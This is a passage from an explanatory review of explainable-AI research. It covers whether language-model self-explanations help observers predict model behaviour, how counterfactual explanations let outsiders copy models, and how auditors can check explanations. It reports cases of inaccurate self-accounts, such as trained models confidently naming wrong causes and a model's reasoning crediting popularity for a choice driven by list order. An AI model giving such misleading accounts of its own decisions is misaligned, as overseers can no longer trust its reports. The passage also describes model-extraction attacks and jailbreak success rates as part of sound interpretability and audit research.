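In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran the test with both people and language models as observers. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers. The observers then predicted how the models would answer altered versions of the questions.

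A weaker language model acting as an observer was about 31 points more accurate when given explanations, and a stronger one was about 15 points more accurate. These observers could decline to guess, so their accuracy may have risen partly because they attempted more questions.

The 28 human participants saw only GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations helped people as well as language models, but the increase in confidence was much clearer than the increase in accuracy.

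The participants' notes on how they made their predictions suggest that they did well when the explanation named a criterion they could apply directly to the altered question, and struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. Sometimes an explanation led them to abandon a correct first guess. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and from this wrongly predicted its answer about police officers.

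### Highlighted evidence and free explanations

A separate method can also explain a model's answer in words, by finding the parts of the text that influenced the answer and putting them into a sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such verbalised attributions with explanations that the models wrote freely. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, the share of exactly correct predictions changed by the following numbers of percentage points.

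| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer (chain of thought) | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and its key words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Highlighted evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
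| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

A plain template that quoted the influential sentence was far more useful than a fluent rewrite of the same kind of evidence. Single words barely helped because they gave too little context. The large advantage of chain of thought is harder to interpret, because in Hong and Roth's experiment with yes-or-no questions, chain of thought was no better than a justification written after the answer.

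Part of the advantage of using a model's reasoning as the explanation may come from leakage. In one example, the question to predict was when an Office of Eastern Medicine began, and the answer was that the passage doesn't say. The model's reasoning nearly gave this away by noting that the passage didn't mention such an office. To estimate how common this was, Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning still improved predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reasoning about the passage that any model could have used.

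Leakage probably doesn't fully account for this, though. Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with and without explanations in the training data, then tested it on new questions without explanations. Only chain-of-thought explanations consistently improved the imitation.

### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of more unusual behaviour. They collected 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another AI look for anything unexpected. The second AI then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

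In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a small function that returns a random number from 2 to 11, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which misled the model about what the code did. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 responses.

In the prediction test, an observer read the conversation and predicted whether one of these edits would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a change of at least 50 percentage points as a yes and a change of at most 15 as a no, and left out edits that fell in between.

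Self-explanations from ordinary models didn't help observers. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on tens of thousands of investigation reports. Each report listed the causes of a behaviour, the edits that demonstrated them and the hypotheses that had failed. After this training, the models' explanations helped the weakest of five observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models named specific edits with great confidence but were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation alone, so they lost more accuracy from convincing mistakes than they gained from the explanations.

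Tools that read a model's internal state were no more useful. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the observer, the AUC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three tools. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, produced descriptions of the model's state that often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but these stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the observer, adding the autoencoder lowered the AUC from 0.793 to 0.654.

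Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always let us predict what it will do in new cases. Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

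### Counterfactuals that models give for themselves

A language model could also explain an answer by stating what change to the input would have changed that answer. Such a counterfactual is valid if the model does change its answer, and minimal if it is also the smallest change that has this effect. For applicant A, savings of 20 would be valid but not minimal, and savings of 9 would be a small change but not valid. In 2025, Mayne and a different group of co-authors described the counterfactuals that language models generate about their own answers as unreliable.

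Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler version of this skill. They added a hint to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. When the hint was the user's opinion, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes before training, and Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. Neither model could identify the cases where the opinion had changed its answer.

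They then trained both models on the measured effects of tens of thousands of edits to other prompts. Qwen3-8B learned to recognise 82% of the cases in which the user's opinion had changed its answer, with false alarms in 9% of the others. The larger model recognised only 11%, but with no false alarms. So models can learn something about their own counterfactual behaviour, but the results vary a lot between models.

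Models don't seem to need special access to their own workings to predict their own behaviour. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, Llama predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for self-explanations of only 2 to 4 percentage points of NSG. If models have privileged knowledge of their decisions, it contributes little in these tests.

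### Training explanations to match behaviour

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model directly for agreement between its explanations and its behaviour. The model writes a rule, for instance about which requests involving discrimination it refuses, and separately answers a particular request of that kind. A scoring procedure then checks whether the rule and the answer are consistent. Training can adjust the rules to fit the answers, the answers to fit the rules, or both.

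Pres and colleagues first tried this with simulated coins, where agreement is easy to calculate. A model had learned to imitate the flips of 100 coins with different biases, but it was poor at stating a coin's bias when it had seen only flips of that coin. They rewarded it for stating biases that matched its own flips. On coins left out of this training, the R² between stated and actual bias, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

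The second experiment concerned refusals by Llama 3.1 8B. A panel of language models judged whether each response followed the stated rule. The researchers tested the rules on 400 new requests near the border between harmful and harmless, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the observer. Training the explanations alone raised the NSG from −9% to 81%. In another test, Gemini read the rules and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rules were accurate. Llama refused 36% of them before training and 92% afterwards.

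Training only the behaviour made the model safer but not easier to predict. Attacks designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, but the NSG was −29%. Training both gave an NSG of 66% and an attack success rate of 3.5%.

An NSG of 81% is far higher than any in Mayne and colleagues' results, but the task was narrower. The observer only had to predict whether the model would refuse, and each rule described a whole category of requests rather than one answer. In Self-CTRL, Pres and colleagues rewarded explanations for agreeing with what the model did, whereas Karvonen's models learned to imitate reports written by an investigator. This difference may be why Self-CTRL produced useful explanations and Karvonen's training produced confident mistakes, though nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

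Rewarding agreement can favour vague rules, because they agree with almost anything. Without safeguards, models tended to settle on the uninformative principle "be safe" for every kind of request. To prevent this, Pres and colleagues used prompts that asked for specific conditions, and judges whose conflicting ethical views led them to disagree about vague rules. The training data also need examples from both sides of the decision boundary. Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that its training data contained little information about when it would refuse.

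### Why the results differ

The type of task seems to account for much of the disagreement between Mayne's group and Karvonen's. In a table with about ten features, an explanation that names the two or three most important ones can help an observer a great deal. In a long conversation, almost any phrase could have caused the model's answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference as a possible reason. But tabular data don't guarantee a good result. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, the NSG ranged from 42.8% for predicting diabetes to 6.0% for dilemmas like the one about the car. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so its explanations there made predictions less accurate overall.

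The choice of altered inputs affects the results of real experiments, as it did for applicant A. In Hong and Roth's test with people, explanations raised accuracy from 76% to 82% when the altered questions added relevant facts to the originals, but lowered it from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 wrote the altered questions. An experiment with only one kind of question could have suggested either that explanations helped or that they did not.

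Observers also make different kinds of errors when predicting a model's answers to altered inputs. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, observers without an explanation expected too many changes. When the model kept its answer, they predicted a different one in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the observer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Hong and Roth's language models tended instead to repeat the original answer. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong and language models had written the follow-up questions, explanations made this repetition 20 to 30 percentage points less common. Explanations can therefore improve accuracy partly by correcting an observer's habit, which is useful but isn't the same as revealing how the model decides.

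Stronger observers usually benefit less. Of Mayne and colleagues' five observers, Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement narrows the difference, but Qwen's NSG is still higher, at 34% against 23%. The same explanations can therefore look better or worse depending on the observer. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, the strongest observers did worse with the trained explanations than with none.

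When Hong and Roth gave the same questions to people and to a language model, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time. Random guesses would match half the time. It is therefore risky to use a language model as a stand-in for the people who will receive the explanations. An explanation that helps GPT-5 mini predict a lender's model might not help applicant B.

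## How many explanations are needed

Applicant B went wrong by relying on A's explanation alone. Whether more explanations would have helped depends on what B wanted from them. Building a working copy of the lender's model may take thousands, although one is enough if the model is simple. An auditor checking that the lender's explanations are honest may need more cases than the lender has customers. Finding out whether the model uses a particular feature often takes only a few explanations.

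### Copying a model with a flat boundary

A linear classifier approves an input x when w·x + b ≥ 0, where w holds one weight per feature. Its decision boundary is flat, so the closest counterfactual to a single input determines the whole boundary.

If a model's decision boundary is flat, a refused applicant's closest counterfactual in straight-line distance is enough to determine it. A ball that grows around the applicant first touches the boundary at this counterfactual. The ball and the boundary don't cross there, so they share a tangent plane. The ball's radius is perpendicular to that plane, so the line from the applicant to the counterfactual is perpendicular to the boundary. One point on a flat boundary and the direction perpendicular to it determine the whole boundary. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) proves that the line is perpendicular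 for any differentiable boundary, flat or curved.

Applicant A's closest counterfactual adds 2 to income and 4 to savings, which gives an income of 32 and savings of 9. The plane through that point and perpendicular to the change is

2 × (income − 32) + 4 × (savings − 9) = 0

This simplifies to income + 2 × savings = 50, which is exactly the loan model's boundary for people with low debts. Someone who believed the loan model was linear would also apply the formula to people with larger debts, and would be wrong about many of them.

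The method fails for B because B's closest counterfactual lies on an edge where two pieces of the boundary meet, so the boundary has no tangent plane there. This counterfactual has an income of 32, savings of 9 and debts of 10, and the same calculation gives the plane 2 × income + 4 × savings − 5 × debts = 50. The plane matches no part of the real boundary, and it would approve A, for whom the left side equals 55.

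The number of explanations needed also depends on who receives them. Lenders usually explain only refusals. For a linear model, Dissanayake and Dutta show that n random queries then succeed with probability 1 − (1 − v)^n, where v is the share of inputs that the model refuses. If v is 45%, five queries succeed 95% of the time. If the lender also explained approvals, one query would always be enough.

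In the loan model, explaining only refusals can hide the 60-point penalty for savings above income. If applicants have incomes from 20 to 60 and savings and debts of up to 20, no refused applicant's closest counterfactual comes near the point where this penalty starts. A counterfactual for an approved applicant with an income of 20, savings of 19.5 and debts of 5 would reveal it, because the nearest refusal is just past the point where savings exceed income.

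### Curved and jagged boundaries

On a curved boundary, each closest counterfactual gives only a plane that touches the boundary at one point. The approved region is convex if every point on a straight line between two approved inputs is also approved. In that case, the region lies entirely on one side of each plane, and together the planes form a flat-faced shape around it. A copy of the model that approves everything inside this shape makes errors only in the gaps between the shape and the region.

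Doubling the number of evenly spaced tangent lines around a circle cuts the total area of the gaps between the lines and the circle to about a quarter. For a circle of radius 1, four lines form a square whose area exceeds the circle's by 0.858. With eight lines the excess is 0.172, and with sixteen it is 0.041.

With more features, progress is slower. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that for a smooth convex boundary in d dimensions, the expected error after n random queries is of the order

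n^(−2/(d−1))

The exponent has an intuitive explanation. The boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions, so n tangent planes divide it into patches roughly n^(−1/(d−1)) wide. The gap between a curved surface and its tangent plane grows with the square of the distance from the point where they touch, which gives the 2 in the exponent.

| Features | Counterfactuals needed to halve the error | Counterfactuals needed to cut the error to a tenth |
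|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 11 | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many |
| 21 | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

The theorem gives a rate for large n, with error measured over evenly spread inputs, many of which may never occur. In simulations with spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than the theorem predicts, but few real models have a convex boundary. For example, the loan model approves someone with an income of 30, savings of 10 and debts of 10, and someone with an income of 50, no savings and debts of 20, but refuses the person halfway between them, who scores 42.5.

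Many neural networks have boundaries made of flat pieces, because they are built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. For these networks, Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell. One closest counterfactual in every cell that the boundary crosses is then enough. The probability that n random queries achieve this is at least

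1 − k × (1 − v)^n

Here k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses, and v is the share of inputs whose closest counterfactual falls in the cell that is hardest to reach. With k = 100 and v = 1%, 917 queries guarantee a 99% chance of success. Lowering v to 0.1% raises the number to 9,206. A single hard-to-reach cell can therefore increase the number of explanations needed tenfold.

These counts leave out the work of finding each closest counterfactual. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, study monotone models, in which raising a feature never turns an approval into a refusal. The obvious search tries every change to one feature, then every pair of changes, and so on. With 100 yes/no features and a decision that takes three changes to flip, this can require 166,750 queries to the model. Their algorithm needs about S^O(Δ) × log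 d queries, where d is the number of features, Δ is the number that have to change, and S is the largest number that could each flip the decision on their own for any one input. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. This guarantee doesn't cover the loan model, because the penalty makes it non-monotone.

### Copying trained models

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, tried to copy neural networks trained on census incomes, criminal reoffending and credit card defaults. They sent each network some inputs and collected its decisions, along with one counterfactual per input from DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues. They then trained their own network on the inputs and counterfactuals, and measured its fidelity, the share of test cases in which it made the same decision as the original.

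With 250 queries, fidelity was about 90% or higher on all three datasets. With 1,000 queries, it was about 94% for incomes, 93% for reoffending and 98% for defaults. Knowing what real inputs looked like helped more than knowing the original network's architecture, which hardly helped. For example, copies of the income model reached only 84% to 86% fidelity when the researchers queried it with random combinations of feature values.

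For comparison, a copy of the income model trained on 8,059 decisions without any counterfactuals had a fidelity of only 81%. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of counterfactuals, because the copy may have learned little more than to predict the lower income class every time. It predicted people's real income class with 76% accuracy, and about 76% of the people in this dataset belong to the lower class.

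High fidelity can also hide serious errors. A copy that matches 94% of decisions could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

The attack works less well when the lender explains only refusals. Training tends to keep a network's boundary some distance from the training examples, but counterfactuals lie almost exactly on the original boundary. If they are all labelled "approved", the copy's boundary shifts towards the refused cases, and the copy approves too many people. Dissanayake and Dutta correct this by penalising the copy only when it scores a counterfactual below the approval threshold. They compared the two approaches with 400 queries on four datasets.

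| Dataset | Fidelity on real cases, ordinary training | Fidelity on real cases, corrected | Fidelity on random inputs, ordinary training | Fidelity on random inputs, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Reoffending | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card defaults | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home equity loans | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The counterfactuals didn't have to be the closest ones. On the home equity data, with 200 queries, five of the six methods of generating counterfactuals produced corrected copies that reached 95% or 96% on real cases. The sixth, designed to produce realistic applicants, gave only 82%. Models whose scores changed more gradually were easier to copy.

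Companies have reason to see this as theft, but Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applicants could benefit from it. Applying for a credit card can lower a person's credit score, so B might prefer to pool explanations with other applicants and estimate the chance of approval before applying.

Gradients reveal a model in even fewer queries. One gradient gives all the weights of a linear model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) also gives an algorithm that recovers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The gradient of such a network at an input is the sum of contributions from the units active there. When a small step in the input switches one unit on or off, the gradient changes by that unit's contribution, so comparing the gradients before and after the step reveals it. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), recovering a network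 with h hidden units takes on the order of h log h gradient queries, however many features it has. An attacker who sees only decisions needs at least on the order of d × h queries.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, copies of a model reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries that returned only decisions. This is partly because each gradient query returns more numbers. The images have 784 pixels, so 10 gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 decisions contain only 1,000 labels.

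### Copying only the neighbourhood

Most applicants don't need a copy of the whole model. Mothilal and colleagues tested whether a few counterfactuals are enough to predict the model's decisions for inputs close to one person's. They simulated that person's guesses with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the same decision as the most similar example in its training data. The training data contained only the original input and up to ten counterfactuals. They tested the classifier on 1,000 random points at each of three distances from the original input.

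On the income data, with four counterfactuals and the smallest distance, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.44 for recognising changed decisions. (F1 combines the share of predicted changes that are real with the share of real changes that are detected, and 1 is perfect.) LIME's linear formula, fitted to 5,000 samples, scored 0.19. The results improved so quickly with the first few counterfactuals that the researchers suggest two may be enough for a reasonable idea of the surroundings.

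That seems optimistic, since a score of 0.44 still means many errors. Nearest-neighbour guessing also has a built-in bias. If A hears only that savings of 10 would have been enough, the classifier places the boundary halfway between 5 and 10. It therefore predicts approval with savings of 8, but A would score 46 and the lender would refuse.

### Checking that explanations are honest

So far, the outsider has trusted the explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how many cases an auditor needs in order to check them. In their setting, the auditor can't choose the inputs and sees only n random cases, each with its decision and its explanation (a region and the simple rule meant to hold there). The auditor first decides how often a rule may be wrong inside its region, for example 10% of the time, and then estimates what share of the explanations have rules that are wrong more often than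 that.

The number of cases depends mainly on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region holds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, one method succeeds with

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²)

cases. Here γ is the limit on how often a rule can be wrong, and ε₁ and ε₂ set how precise the estimate has to be. The method splits the cases into two halves and uses the second half to test the explanations given in the first.

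Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that no auditor can do much better. Unless n exceeds roughly 1/λ, for any auditor and almost any population there is a model with box-shaped explanations for which the auditor has at least a one in three chance of a wrong estimate. The basic reason is that only cases inside a region are evidence about its rule, and a region of size λ contains n × λ cases on average. The difficult part of the proof is ruling out that an auditor could combine weak evidence from many regions. To do this, the proof chooses the model at random, so that a handful of cases from a region carry no information about which kind of model it is.

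The table shows how many random cases an auditor would need for about 100 of them to fall inside a region.

| Region | Share of the population | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Income below 35 and savings below 7.5" | 14.1% | 710 |
| The ball around A that the closest counterfactual guarantees | 2.3% | 4,270 |
| Linear explanation of the three spheres, 10 dimensions | at most 1 in 19,683 | 2 million |
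| Linear explanation of the three spheres, 20 dimensions | at most 1 in 1.16 billion | 116 billion |

In 20 dimensions, finding even one more case inside the region would take about a billion cases on average. The spheres are an extreme example, and simple rules for tables of data are often easy to check. But Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers who pool their explanations can't verify them when the model has many features. They add that passing the audit wouldn't prove that explanations are trustworthy, since a rule can match the model and still mislead people in some other way.

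Dasgupta and colleagues reach a similar result by counting explanations instead of measuring regions. To estimate consistency, they compare each case with the other cases that received the same explanation. If there are K different explanations, a sufficient number of cases for a mean squared error of at most ε is

n = K × (12/ε) × log(3/ε)

They tested their estimator on decision trees that served as both model and explanation, so the true consistency was 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, and therefore 2,048 possible explanations, the estimate reached 0.9 after 4,300 cases. The formula requires far more, about 14 million with ε = 0.01, because it has to hold for every population.

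A simpler calculation comes much closer. If all 2,048 leaves were equally common, about 12% of 4,300 cases would be alone in their leaf. The estimator counts such cases as zero, so it would return 0.88.

If every explanation is unique, no number of cases is enough to estimate consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explanation methods that look identical in every finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. Rounding the explanations can help by making some of them coincide. It raised the estimated consistency of SHAP on the census data from 0.02 to as much as 0.95. But the auditor has then checked the rounded explanations, which contain less information than the ones people received.

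Auditors do much better if they can choose their own inputs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) suggests checking a rule by sampling cases that satisfy it and running the model on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 such cases are enough to estimate the rule's precision to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region the rule covers. This is a strong argument for giving auditors direct access to the model.

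Closest counterfactuals are harder to check. To test whether anything closer would change the decision, Yadav and colleagues sample points in the ball around the applicant and shrink it whenever they find a closer counterfactual. If they find none, one may still exist. The auditor also can't detect, with any number of queries, that the lender is answering all of them with a different model from the one it uses for customers. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries.

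### Testing whether one feature matters

An auditor can check whether a lender's model uses the applicant's sex without having a copy of the model. Yadav and colleagues call a feature sensitive if at least one pair of inputs differs only in that feature and gets different decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs that differ only in sex. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, testing 299 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

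For a linear classifier, one closest counterfactual is enough to tell which features the classifier uses. It changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero.

For other models, this inference holds in only one direction. If a closest counterfactual changes a feature, the model must use that feature. Undoing that change would give an input closer to the applicant, which must therefore get the original decision. The two inputs are then the kind of pair the auditor is looking for. B's closest counterfactual lowers debts from 15 to 10. With debts back at 15, the score falls from 50 to 36.5, which proves that debts matter. But a model can also use a feature that a closest counterfactual leaves unchanged, as A's does with debts.

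Rules like those from Anchors help less reliably. Yadav and colleagues show that a lender can choose truthful rules that cover only cases far from the decision boundary, so the auditor learns no more from them than from the decisions themselves. With more typical rules, an auditor could learn a linear model of the census data from fewer than half as many queries.

They also tested decision trees, where the explanation is the path of conditions leading to the decision. The auditor looks for the feature on that path. If it isn't there, the auditor changes one value on the path to reach a different branch, and asks again.

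| Dataset and feature | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that use the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, sex | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Census incomes, sex | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit card defaults, sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest types, wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

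The comparison slightly favours explanations because the auditor stops as soon as the feature appears on a path, even though a tree can split on a feature and still make the same decision on both sides. Random testing has to continue until it finds a decision that changes. However, this can't account for all of a difference of ten times or more.

These numbers also assume that the tree uses the feature. To establish that a tree never uses it, the auditor has to explore the whole tree, so the number of queries grows with the number of nodes. An auditor may therefore need many more queries to clear a lender accused of discrimination than to confirm the accusation.

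Yadav and colleagues describe a general strategy for such tests. The auditor tracks all the models that fit the answers so far, chooses the query that will rule out the most of them, and stops once all remaining models agree on the property in question. This can happen long before only one model is left.

### Can uninformative explanations add up?

The strategy works only if explanations rule out enough models. Günther and colleagues proved that a single explanation is often uninformative, in that the set of models compatible with it is as complex as the original set. They add that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them together will be too.

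This is true for gradients over the class of all differentiable functions. Such a function can have the required gradient in a tiny region around one applicant, and it can do the same around each of a thousand applicants.

The argument also applies to weak counterfactuals, since a tree of unlimited depth can fit a thousand extra decisions as easily as one. It applies to SHAP too, because a thousand SHAP explanations all imply the same average score. They do not determine the scores of people who share no exact feature value with the applicants explained, which is almost everyone.

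For rules that are not perfectly precise, however, the claim can fail. Suppose the lender gives two refused applicants different rules, each with its exact precision:

- "We refuse 97.9% of applicants with income below 35 and savings below 10."
- "We refuse 75% of applicants with income between 30 and 35 and savings between 7.5 and 10."

Both rules are true of the loan model (the first figure is exactly 47/48). Over trees of any depth, each is uninformative on its own, because the exceptions could be anywhere in its box. But the second box lies inside the first. In the population used here, the first box holds 18.75% of applicants, so its exceptions make up 0.39% of the population. The second box holds 1.56%, and its exceptions also make up 0.39%. The second box therefore contains all the exceptions, and the lender must refuse everyone in the rest of the first box. Together, the two rules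 determine the decision for 17.2% of applicants, so they are informative. This would rarely work so well in practice, because the observer must know the exact precisions and the population, but it shows that the claim has to be checked for each method.

Where the claim holds, it doesn't contradict the successful reconstructions, because they assume much smaller classes of models. The theorems of Dissanayake and Dutta assume decision boundaries that are either smooth and convex or made of flat pieces. They also mostly use closest counterfactuals, which are informative even when the class of models is very large. Milli and colleagues assume a network with a limited number of hidden units.

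The experiments of Aïvodji and colleagues look more like a contradiction, because DiCE guarantees only weak counterfactuals and the researchers proved nothing about the networks they copied. But the copies were also neural networks, so their training probably favoured the same kinds of functions as the original training had.

Ordinary decisions are uninformative by the same standard. A deep enough tree can reproduce any number of a lender's observed decisions and still treat the next applicant in any way. If this made it impossible to learn about new cases, no model could learn from data either. The claim is therefore about what an observer can conclude without assuming anything about the model. Some assumptions are reasonable for models trained in the usual way.

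They are less reasonable for an auditor who suspects the lender of hiding something. A lender that wanted to treat a small group unfairly could build a model that behaves smoothly where the auditor is likely to have many cases and breaks the pattern only for that group.

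## Choosing and combining local explanations

An auditor who collects thousands of explanations can't read them all, so they have to pick a few to read or combine many into a summary. Either method can miss the cases that matter.

### Picking cases to read

SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, picks cases whose explanations include different features. The reader sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The method then takes four steps.

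1. Explain every case with LIME. Put the sizes of the weights, without their signs, in a table W with one row per case and one column per feature.
2. Give each feature j an importance score I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), which is high if the feature has large weights in many explanations.
3. Define the coverage c(V) of a set of cases V as the total importance of the features that have a non-zero weight in at least one of its explanations.
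4. Start with an empty set and keep adding the case that raises c(V) the most, until there are B cases.

Each feature counts only once, so coverage has diminishing returns. Adding an explanation that uses the words "Posting" and "Host" to an empty set gains the importance of both words. If the set already has an explanation with "Posting", it gains only the importance of "Host". In general, if V is part of a larger set U, then

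c(V ∪ {i}) − c(V) ≥ c(U ∪ {i}) − c(U)

Such a function is submodular. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every dataset. But the greedy selection in step 4 always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest coverage possible with B cases.

To see why, suppose the best B cases have a coverage of OPT. Adding all of them to the current set would close the gap between its coverage and OPT. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of them must close at least 1/B of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After B steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B × OPT, which is less than OPT/e, or about 37% of OPT.

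The same argument applies when someone chooses which changes to suggest to applicants. Suppose a different lender has refused ten applicants and can publish only two suggestions.

| Suggested change | Applicants it helps | Number helped |
|---|---|---|
| Save more | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| Earn more | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 5 |
| Owe less | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 5 |

Greedy selection starts with "save more". Adding either of the other changes then reaches two more people, for a total of eight. The best pair, "earn more" and "owe less", reaches all ten. Greedy selection therefore gets 80% of the best result here. For two choices, it is guaranteed to get at least 1 − (1/2)² = 75%. The guarantee is relative to the best pair, so if that pair reached only 20% of applicants, greedy selection might reach only 15%.

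Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME on the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. Crowd workers had to choose between two classifiers, one trained on the original posts and the other on posts with many misleading words removed. The first did better on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). After seeing explanations for six documents, workers correctly chose the second more often when SP-LIME had picked the documents than when they were picked at random.

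The choice of cases also mattered in another of their experiments, where 27 graduate students judged a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The students saw ten photos, including a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. After they saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But the researchers had deliberately introduced the fault, so they knew which photos would reveal it.

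SP-LIME's coverage is a share of features, not of inputs, so it can hide differences in how much a feature counts from one input to another. Near applicant A, the loan model's slopes are 1 for income, 2 for savings and 0 for debts. Near B, they are 1, 0.5 and 0. If these are the only two explanations, the importance scores are √2 ≈ 1.41 for income and √2.5 ≈ 1.58 for savings, and A's explanation alone has a coverage of 2.99. SP-LIME would treat B's explanation as redundant because it uses the same two features, even though A's explanation is wrong for B, where savings count for less. Since SP-LIME's table ignores signs, the same would happen if more savings lowered B's score.

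### One change for many people

An auditor can look for changes that work for whole groups instead of picking individual explanations. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced a method for this called AReS. Its summaries consist of rules that each specify a subgroup, a condition and a change. One rule might be "for applicants with debts of at most 10: if savings are below 10, raise them to 10".

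AReS searches for a set of rules that balances several goals. Coverage is the number of refused people to whom at least one rule applies. AReS counts failures separately, so the rule "if savings are below 10, raise them to 10" covers both A and B even though it fails for B. Size is the number of rules, and AReS also limits the number of conditions and subgroups. Cost combines how hard each feature is to change with how much it has to change.

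To estimate how hard features are to change, Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking experts to compare them in pairs. If experts call income harder to change than savings in three comparisons out of four, the model they use gives income a difficulty score ln 3 ≈ 1.1 higher than that of savings. AReS adds up these scores over its rules, counting each rule once whether one person needs it or a thousand do.

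The AReS search is slow, and most of its candidate rules are redundant. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2022) rebuilt AReS in *Global Counterfactual Explanations* and tested it on a German credit dataset. For 84% of the people refused credit, one set of 119,708 candidates contained a change that would reverse the decision. Evaluating the whole set took 300 seconds, but the candidates evaluated in the first 5 seconds already covered 84%. AReS also has to divide continuous features such as income into bins. Too few bins make the suggested changes unrealistically large, and too many make the search take too long.

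A bigger problem is that a rule with a fixed change prescribes the same change for everyone in the group, even if they need different amounts. For example, three applicants each have an income of 30 and debts of 5, but their savings are 1, 5 and 8, so they need 9, 5 and 2 more in savings. "Save 5 more" is enough for only two of them. "Save 9 more" is enough for all three, but it raises the average cost from 5 to 9.

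Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, avoid much of this by fixing only the direction of the change. Each person x gets the changed input

x′ = x + k × δ
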